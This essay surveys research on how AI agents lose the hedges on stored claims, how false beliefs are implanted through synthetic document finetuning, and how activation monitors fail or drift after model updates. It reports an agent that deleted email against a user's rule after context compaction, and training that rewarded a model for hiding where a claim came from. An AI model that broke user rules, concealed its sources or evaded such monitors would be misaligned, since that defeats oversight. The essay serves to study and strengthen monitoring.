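Most claims disappeared. Of those that survived, 57% in Kwon's test and 68% in Zhan's had lost their qualifications. Dropping claims can also hide a system's tendency to overstate them. When Zhan and colleagues required one of the simpler set-ups to keep the claims, the share stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

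Claims from informal talk seem most at risk of losing their standing. Kwon reports that in an earlier collection of memory entries, this happened in 55% of those based on conversational hearsay, compared with 7% of those based on business email. An agent's suppositions are probably more like the hearsay than the email.

### What an agent does with a bare claim

Agents tend to act on a claim that has lost its qualification. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports a test in which an agent had to decide whether to grant requests from Alice, a user who was not an administrator. All five models tested granted requests beyond her real clearance when the agent's memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", but four of the five granted none of them when it read "rumor has it Alice is an admin". Two commercial memory products turned a hedged remark into a flat statement every time, while a store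 that kept the original wording never did. These were small, constructed scenarios by one independent researcher, so they show that the wording can matter but not how often it would in practice.

Zhan and colleagues found that agents given a claim without its source acted on it in 50.3% of cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of cases where they should have. The rates were nearly equal because nothing in the stored claim distinguished the two kinds of case.

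Summaries drop instructions as well. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user told an agent not to delete email without approval. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it broke the rule in 30, and the summary had left the rule out in 28 of them. Restating the rule cut the violations only to 13, so its omission wasn't the only cause. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three was missing after the first summary and two in three after the tenth. Saving the full history to a file didn't consistently improve performance, which suggests that agents make limited use of evidence they have to look up.

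Other results are more encouraging. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that each time most models rewrote their memory, they kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude's notes on 2,000 drug facts shrank to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude got eight right, said it no longer had the other 12, and made nothing up.

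A model can detect a missing fact because it leaves a gap, but a missing "suppose" is harder to detect because the remaining sentence is still complete. The results therefore don't conflict, and a test that counts only surviving facts would miss the loss of "suppose".

Evidence stored outside the agent's context can limit the damage. In Chen's experiment, moving the summary from the earliest point in the task to the latest lowered the success rate for web searches from 52.9% to 34.6% but raised it for programming from 64.0% to 86.1%. A search agent's findings exist mainly in its context, while a programming agent's changes stay in the files. The migration agent could also reread the backup log if it had reason to doubt its note.

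### Errors that return as evidence

Agents fairly often store memories that their history doesn't support, and checking memories before storing them doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), 78 of 391 stored memories were either unsupported or contradicted by the history. When Qwen was asked to check each memory before storing it, it let through 77% to 85% of the bad ones, depending on how much history it saw and how it was told to check.

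*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that gets written into a new memory. If the migration agent copies the database again because of its note, the error has affected its behaviour. If it then writes "made a fresh copy after the backup failure", the error is also in a new memory. The notes file now contains two lines that seem to confirm each other, though both come from the same supposition.

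Repeated rewriting can also spoil good material. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, then had it build a file of lessons from the correct solutions, updating the file after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all of them, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage, not the solutions it learned from.

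The fall from 100% may be somewhat exaggerated, because the test used only puzzles that the model had already solved, and a model can solve a puzzle once by luck. A repeat with 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, gives a safer comparison. Accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. Accuracy also fell for agents that controlled their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80%, and then fell to 68% by step 400.

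In several of the tests, keeping the record of each attempt and appending new ones worked about as well as the rewritten lessons. Appending also preserves any information in each record about where its content came from, but the file grows with every task, and eventually something has to be cut or summarised.

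## What happens when invented content is trained into the weights

Deleting "backup failed" from the migration agent's notes no longer helps once a developer has trained a later version of the agent on those notes. Researchers study the effects of such training by deliberately training a model on a false claim and seeing how the model then treats it.

### Baking cakes at 450°F

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe it or not*, used it on Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. One of their claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

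1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks up particular documents, writes them, and criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.
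4. They train the model to predict the text of all 80,000 documents, as in pretraining, but not to produce the tag.

This training rewards the model only for predicting text, so it could in principle learn to write convincing articles that recommend a hotter oven for cakes and still give 350°F when asked what temperature to use.

Slocum and colleagues therefore tested how deeply the models held 24 such claims, using three tests that are close to the functional definition of belief. The first checks whether the model uses the claim in distantly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. The second checks whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors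 in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third checks whether truth probes classify the claim the same way they classify genuine knowledge.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Kind of false claim | Example | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the strictest probes couldn't tell such claims from real knowledge |
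| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the strictest probes missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and probes detected it |

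The original model already found many of the claims in the first row plausible, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The last row shows that a belief can be brittle. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce its average belief in six implanted claims, two of which contradicted basic knowledge. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was the common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

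Stating a claim in the prompt worked almost as well as training when the model had to use the claim, but the model often abandoned prompted claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe still classified most prompted claims as true, much as Lampinen's probes classified a role-playing model's false answers as factual. The probe's output was therefore little help in predicting whether the model would keep a claim when challenged.

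For their strictest probes, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They trained 20 false and 20 true claims into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims it had not been trained on. They then fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out. In one such probe, some of the features that counted towards "false" normally respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the implanted falsehoods may have kept something like Leslie's quotation marks. But the probe also relied on how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so it may have been detecting the documents' writing style.

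### Documents that deny their own claims

All the documents in those experiments presented the claim as true. In 2026, another group of researchers trained models on documents containing warnings not to believe the claim, and the models mostly came to assert it anyway. The researchers called this effect negation neglect.

They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. They generated documents as before, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each saying the content was fabricated. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, and asked it 50 questions.

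| What the model had seen | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in its context only | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The model largely heeded the warnings when they were in its context, so it could understand them. When trained on the same text, it learned the story but not the warnings. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of Qwen3.5. Training the smaller Qwen on claims labelled as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, raised its belief rate from 12% to more than 97%.

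Correcting the claim worked better than warning about it. When the documents also named the real winner, Noah Lyles, or gave the equivalent fact for other claims, the belief rate fell to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. Belief then fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, which said that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this second claim when asked an open question but still filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. When the model was not trained to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

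Putting the heading "Suppositions only" above a list of notes would probably do little to keep the migration agent from believing the notes after training on them. Writing "the backup did not fail" probably would keep it from believing that the backup failed. A bare "Suppose the backup failed" lies somewhere between the two, and these experiments don't settle whether the agent would come to believe it.

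The models were able to represent a claim as false while also learning to predict documents full of it. The researchers tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the smaller Qwen on the repeatedly negated documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not support the claim. The model learned to reject the claim in conversation, and it predicted the documents as well as a model trained without the questions. When the researchers continued training on the documents alone, belief in the eruption quickly returned.

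A set of weights consistent with the warnings therefore existed, but further training moved the model away from it. The researchers call this an inductive bias towards representing claims as true, and do not establish its cause. One possible cause is that most sentences in such a document describe the event as real, and a model that represents it as real can predict them more easily. The warnings are a small part of the text, and a model can learn to predict them separately.

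Language models know Hogwarts isn't real, although they have read a great deal about it. They have also read a great deal that discusses Hogwarts as part of a series of books and films. Many ordinary sentences are about its status as fiction, unlike a warning attached to a news report. A model can also decide for itself that something is fiction. According to an informal account of one run, the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on an invented earthquake in San Francisco, without any warnings, and the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film.

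### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that models can learn to do something like absorbing more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous forum. This suggests that models can sometimes use a label outside the sentence.

The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. The first kind was definitions of who each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. The second kind was questions and answers that gave facts about the aliases, such as that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with those facts, and definitions with the second tag never did.

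In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, each carrying one of the two tags, with no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned about the tags earlier.

The effect was small and the data were artificial. The model also absorbed unreliable definitions to some extent. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, so a tag could outweigh the evidence.

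Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it answered questions about an alias, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe failed when the tag came before the alias, which was the standard word order, but succeeded when the alias came first. In the standard order, then, a source's reliability affected how much the model learned from it but left no trace of the source that a linear probe could detect. Similarly, a person may believe more of what she reads in a good newspaper and later forget where she read it.

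These results are compatible with negation neglect if models learn to use a label only when it helps them predict something else. Pythia needed the tags to work out which definitions would help with the questions. In the experiments with warnings, the warnings didn't help the model predict anything else in the documents. The researchers who discovered negation neglect tried, on a small scale, to teach models what the warnings meant, with mixed or negative results. Training on many true and false claims, with questions that depend on the labels, would be a fairer test.

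### A model that stops citing its source

A model can track where a fact came from without special training, as long as the fact is in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a tagged section of Qwen3-8B's instructions. When the original model went along with one of these facts, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. This is correct source monitoring, which Sutradhar and Roger set out to remove.

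Safety researchers sometimes want to see how a model behaves when it holds a false belief, such as that it isn't being tested, but synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each set of beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever the tag contained. They had a language model write about ten thousand false facts, generated documents for each, and placed the relevant fact in the tag before every document. They then trained their model to predict the documents but not the tags, so its training data contained many examples of text that relied on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag.

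Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the tag in its instructions contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained model introduced the claim in its reasoning with the words "I remember".

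Training also made the model harder to correct. On a set of 80 facts, the original model still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, while the trained model did so in 47%. Sutradhar and Roger then used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's activations at the end of the tag. For the original model, the lens's ten highest-ranked words included an average of 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it had lost the internal signs of falsity as well as the habit of citing the prompt.

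The loss partly extended to untagged statements. When false statements appeared in the instructions without a tag, the trained models showed about a fifth as many signs of falsity as the original model.

Larger models may have some protection. After training on 1,000 or more tagged facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of them, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It mostly followed the tag and cited the prompt when it did.

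### Rewarding silence about the source

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. A judge read each response, including the reasoning, and rewarded it only if the model treated the false fact as true and never named the prompt as its source. This raised the share of false facts that survived two rebuttals from 47% to 55% and made the model cite the prompt less often.

They warn that the result is hard to interpret, because the reward is almost the same as the belief rate. A model could earn the reward by believing the fact, or by still treating it as an instruction but no longer saying so.

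In some of their failed runs, the measure was badly misleading. In one, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning. In another, the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions, 78% to 93% of the responses that accepted the fact still cited the prompt.

The Jacobian lens is a better check here because the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, facts with more signs of falsity in the lens were less likely to survive the rebuttals (correlation −0.37), so the lens still picked up something about how firmly the model held each fact. That evidence would become suspect too if a developer also trained the model to lower the lens reading. Similarly, if a developer penalised the migration agent for writing "this is only a guess", the agent would write it less often,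 and the phrase's absence would no longer be much evidence that the agent had checked anything.

### Telling olivine from orrenite

A single false belief might do little harm if everything else stayed the same. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, probe readings for unrelated control beliefs remained largely stable in Llama-3 8B. But a model's more general ability to tell real things from invented ones can suffer.

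Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, introduced a simple test for this. The experimenter asks, for example, "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", starts the answer with "It is", and reads the probabilities of the next word. The model's estimate that an entity e is real is:

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Sutradhar and Roger adapted the test, pairing each of 24 invented things with a real thing of the same type, such as the made-up mineral orrenite with olivine. Separation is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

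| Qwen3-8B | Average p(e), real things | Average p(e), invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on a single false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All the damage came from accepting invented things, none of which had appeared in the model's training data. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, training on a single fact lowered separation only from 0.992 to 0.925. This fits the idea that a status is harder to change when many ordinary sentences discuss it.

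The tag-trained model probably did better partly because its training data included ordinary conversations with answers from the original model. The 95% ranges for its separation and the original model's separation overlap, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

Nutter and colleagues call the damage "reality drift", and it was more severe in their own experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents designed to give it hidden habits, such as promoting itself. In the model's estimates of what was real, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 87 percentage points to 31. Its estimate of the probability that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%. Truth probes also showed a smaller gap, but mainly because real things had come to look less real, whereas in the model's estimates made-up things had come to look more real.

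Putting a tag at the start of each document reduced the drift. In the models trained directly, the average estimate for made-up things fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, but the habits the researchers wanted to instil also became weaker. Their preferred remedy is grafting. They train the base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and add the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant:

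grafted weights = assistant's weights + (base weights after training − base weights before)

Grafting left a separation of 70 points instead of 31. Nutter and colleagues suspect that directly training an assistant interferes with what it learned in becoming one. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect injected concepts to the same stage of training, so that stage may be a vulnerable one for self-monitoring in general. Grafting helped less in the largest model tested, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it avoided 37% of the drift in a single run.

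### Training on the model's own output

In these experiments the researchers chose the false claims, but a developer who trains each new model on text from the previous one passes on whatever that text contains. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when this goes on for several generations with no fresh data, rare content can disappear first, and later models can produce a narrow and increasingly distorted range of text. They called this model collapse.

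Chance alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each new model writes 1,000 documents that reproduce every fact at its previous frequency, on average. The chance that the next collection leaves the fact out is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

A fact that drops out can't come back. After ten rounds, about 84% of the facts are gone. Since the average number of mentions, counting lost facts as zero, stays at one, the remaining facts appear about six times each on average.

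An invented claim that starts in one document has the same odds of surviving. If it does, it too appears in about six documents after ten rounds, and someone who counted mentions would think it well supported. The migration agent could create the same false corroboration in its notes when it wrote a second line based on the first.

Keeping real data prevents much of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found that their language model deteriorated much less when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, earlier work had shown that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it stays within a fixed limit if the data accumulate. The i-th batch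 is then only 1/i of the total, so the random error it adds shrinks as 1/i²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error then stays within about 1.64 times that of the first round, however long the process continues. Their experiments with language and image models showed a similar contrast. Dohmatob and colleagues were less optimistic. They argued that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though requiring continued improvement is a stricter standard than avoiding a steady decline.

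Training a model on its own output can also be useful if the output is well selected. In experiments across three domains, models often became more factual when they trained on their own answers that they had judged to be true than when they trained on reference material. But this filter lets through whatever the model already believes, so an agent that relied on the note "backup failed" would pass it as fact.

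Mixing in real documents doesn't solve that problem either, because it neither removes nor marks the invented content. A weight update reliably keeps content that appears often enough. Whether it also keeps the content's status as invented or observed depends on how the text expresses that status and whether the model needs it to predict anything else. If the agent wrote in many places in its notes that the backup did not fail, its successor would probably learn this, but might still be unable to say whether anyone had read it in a log.

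## Why a frozen, saved model is easier to monitor

If the developer saved the migration agent's weights before training it on its notes, an investigator can load the old version and ask both versions about the backup. If only the new version answers that the backup failed, the claim probably came from that training. Without the saved copy, it would be much harder to rule out that the model already contained the claim before the training.

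### What a checkpoint permits

A checkpoint lets an investigator run the same input again. Suppose an agent wrote "backup failed" and nobody recorded its activations. If the weights and the text survive, the investigator can recompute those activations and read them with a probe built later.

The investigator can also change one thing and keep the rest the same, as Lindsey did when he injected "bread" at different points in the same conversation. A psychologist can't return a person to their state from a minute ago and try something else.

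Reloading also makes testing a monitor on thousands of cases practical. Dijkstra and Fleming could surprise each person only once, but a reloaded model has no memory of the previous trial. An experimenter could give it 3,000 notes whose origin she knows and count the monitor's mistakes. After 3,000 trials without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 0.1%, compared with 3% after 100 trials. The notes have to differ, because repeating one prompt at temperature 0 adds almost no information.

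Finally, a developer who finds that an update has damaged a model can go back to the old version. This restores only the weights. It won't recover a database the agent deleted, and if the restored agent opens the same notes, it will read "backup failed" again.

### Saving enough to repeat a run

The weights don't determine a run by themselves. To repeat one, an investigator also needs:

- the model's configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
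- the exact text, including the system instructions, the template that marks each speaker's turn, and any notes or memory carried over from earlier sessions
- the replies that came back from tools, since the server may answer differently today
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the numerical precision, the software versions and the type of processor

Model updates can change more than the weights, and these other changes are easy to miss. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined 18 pairs of earlier and later public models. In seven pairs, the configuration changed along with the weights. Some later models also received different text for the same prompt, for example because the new release added default system instructions.

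The processor matters because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine kept three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 would come to 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) would come to 1.01. Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers. This hardly affected their monitor, whose false alarm rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value. Generated text is more sensitive because a rounding difference can decide between two next words that are almost equally likely, after which the two runs produce different text.

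### What happens to a probe when the model changes

An operator may test a monitor on one version of a model and then use it on another. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how well this works. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and applied the probes unchanged. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

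Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. The others used LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. A developer can keep the extra weights separate, merge them into the original weights, or train them on a model that is already quantized. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

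| Update | Cells | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all kinds) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast makes sense, since quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs and finetuning is meant to change them. But the 2,520 cells aren't separate experiments, because merging the extra weights makes almost no difference, so the two middle rows are nearly the same, and all the finetuning results come from four training runs on each of two models. The percentages describe those eight finetuned models well but don't reliably predict the results for another one.

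The monitors also differed a great deal. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a monitor that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the finetuning had trained the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain the first figure. If so, training on an agent's notes could especially weaken a monitor that looks for suppositions. However, safety training left the last monitor fairly stable, so training on what a monitor detects doesn't always weaken it.

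### How a probe recovers

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Finetuning had mostly moved the information to a different direction rather than erasing it.

For example, the two-activation truth probe from earlier had weights (2, −2), and it gave a true statement with activations (2, 1) a score of 2. If finetuning swaps the roles of the two activations, the same statement produces (1, 2), and the old probe gives it −2, or "false". A new probe would learn the weights (−2, 2) and work as well as the old one did before finetuning.

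Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, but realignment doesn't. The experimenter runs the same unlabelled sentences through both versions of the model and fits a table of numbers, A, that turns each new list of activations into approximately the old one:

A h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe is then applied to A h_new. In the example, A swaps the two numbers back. The experimenter can discover the swap just by seeing that (2, 1) has become (1, 2) and (5, 4.5) has become (4.5, 5), without knowing which sentences are true. Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC and returned to about 0.855, where they had started. The method needs the old model's activations, which is another reason to keep a checkpoint.

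A probe can still work after some movement in a model's internal representations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's output. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but on the main test set AUROC fell by at most 0.011, and in one case it rose by 0.027.

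A probe's score is a weighted sum, so it responds only to movement along the probe's own direction. AUROC also changes slowly when it is high. In a simple model with two equal bell curves, a 30° rotation keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between the classes, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes in the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the distance.

These results look more encouraging than Duan's, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to because their methods differed. Tsatsos used XSTest, the set of prompts behind Duan's most stable monitor, and chose a good layer for each model, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. Layer choice also mattered for Shire and Kim. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 at the layers they had selected but fell by as much as 0.11 at others.

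Probes that use coordinates relative to a set of anchors may also help. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that these probes lost less performance after updates than standard ones. However, they sometimes failed to transfer even when the new model still contained the relevant information.

### The same ranking with more false alarms

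AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold, and an update to the model can make that threshold wrong without changing the ranking.

Suppose a monitor scores each claim in the agent's notes for signs that it was imagined. Scores for verified claims follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for imagined claims average 2 with the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the verified claims. Then an update raises every score by 0.5. The same threshold now flags 12.6% of the verified claims, because it catches any that scored above 1.145 before the update.

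| Change in every score | Verified claims flagged | Imagined claims flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Up by 0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 0.92 |
| Down by 0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.92 |

The last row is more worrying because an operator might conclude from the drop in alarms that the agent had become more careful, when the monitor was missing most of the agent's suppositions.

Shire and Kim found both kinds of shift in real models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. When they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.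 AUROC hardly changed in any of the 18 tests, so Duan's criteria would have flagged none of them.

Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts. In the invented example, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would give 3.4% after the same rise. That is more than three times the target, compared with two and a half times for the 5% threshold. False alarms doubled in ten real cases at the 1% setting, but in only five of those at the 5% setting.

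Repairing the threshold is fairly easy. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the old threshold, scores them with the new model, and moves the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false alarm rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The detection rate doesn't necessarily recover. For the Mistral chat model, it was 35% after the repair, compared with 40% before the update.

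Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. It preserved the ranking, but the false alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another. An operator who realigns a probe should still measure its false alarm rate.

A threshold can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection. Even when the weights are frozen, what people type can change, and so can the internal state that a conversation produces. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, that state was enough to reverse a truth probe's readings.

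### Truth and origin are harder cases

None of Duan's four monitors tested for truth or origin. The general lesson probably carries over, since a truth probe also reads a direction that finetuning can move, though the percentages may differ.

The best direct evidence on truth comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who checked their result on character training with a probe from the original model. For Llama at layer 56, the unchanged probe measured a shift of only 0.04 towards "true" in the character's period beliefs, relative to matched falsehoods. The shift was 0.39 when they kept the probe's direction but reset its scale, using the trained model's own true and false statements to set 0 and 1. They conclude that the first figure was low because of calibration. Someone relying on the old scale would have thought that the training barely changed what the model represented as true.

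An update can also change which falsehoods a truth probe can detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares base models with chat models on several kinds of truth and lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on sycophantic lying worked much better on the other kinds in base models than in chat models, and so did probes trained on the other kinds and tested on sycophantic lying. A truth probe that detects sycophantic lying in a base model could therefore miss it in the chat model.

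Updating a model can also make the test labels wrong. Duan could use the same labels after every update because whether a message contains a phone number doesn't depend on the model that reads it. Training also doesn't change the truth of "backup failed" or the fact that it did not come from a log, but it can change the agent's attitude to the claim. If a supposition becomes a belief, the old label "supposed" is wrong, and the test will mark a monitor down for correctly reporting a belief. The tester has to establish the attitude again by challenging the model and seeing what it does with the claim.

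Realignment could even hide an update that turned many suppositions into beliefs at once. It maps new activations back to their old positions, so the map might reverse the shift from supposition to belief, and the old probe would still classify the new beliefs as suppositions. Fitting the map on sentences unrelated to the new training would reduce this risk.

The reason a probe survives an update also matters. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's activations on a question whether it would answer correctly. A network trained on an early checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between internal states and correct answers stays stable through training.

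Another possibility is that the networks mainly learned which questions are hard, since that changes little from one checkpoint to the next. The paper's own test with damaged models suggests this. Adding random noise to the weights lowered the model's actual average score from 50% to 29%, but lowered the predicted average only from 52% to 46%. The ranking of the questions stayed almost as good as before.

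The same doubt applies to Tsatsos's probes. On the second collection of prompts, one probe scored 0.669, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.640. A text-only classifier keeps working after every update to the model because the text stays the same, but for the same reason it can't detect that the model has started to believe something.

### Static or copyable?

Because a system that never stops learning is still digital, its operator can pause it, copy its weights, working memory and notes, and run all of these tests on the copy. Most of the advantages of a checkpoint therefore come from being able to copy the system rather than from the system staying unchanged. Psychologists can't copy a human brain, which hinders them more than the fact that it constantly changes.

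Saving regular copies takes a modest amount of storage. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so nightly copies for a year would need about 5 terabytes. Saving a copy after every word would be impractical, but the operator could log all the inputs and random choices and recompute the steps between two copies. The recomputation must be more exact than for a frozen model, because if the system updates its weights as it runs, small rounding differences enter the weights and can grow.

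Another advantage of a static system is that old test results still describe it. Suppose the migration agent updates its weights every night and a full test of its monitor takes five days. The agent will have changed five times by the time the results arrive, so the operator never has results for the current version.

Even one night's small update may do a lot of damage. Shire and Kim finetuned a Mistral model on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the false alarm rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps in all three. They ran each training only once, so the order may be partly luck, but the results don't suggest that short updates are safe. Small risks also accumulate. If each nightly update had a 2% chance of breaking the monitor, the chance of it having broken would be about one half after 34 nights.

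Quick checks can cover part of the gap. Shire and Kim estimated the new false alarm rate from only the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first group of tests, this method flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. An operator could run this check every night, though it wouldn't show whether the monitor still caught imagined claims. Duan found that measurements made before an update help predict which probes will fail, so a tester who is short of time can test those probes first.

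It is safer to let one copy of the agent learn while an older, fully tested copy does the work. The working copy would then be at least five days out of date, which is usually acceptable in exchange for a tested monitor. But this makes monitoring easier only because the working copy is frozen again. If an agent has to use what it learns by the next morning, its monitor has to change with it.

### A monitor that learns along with the system

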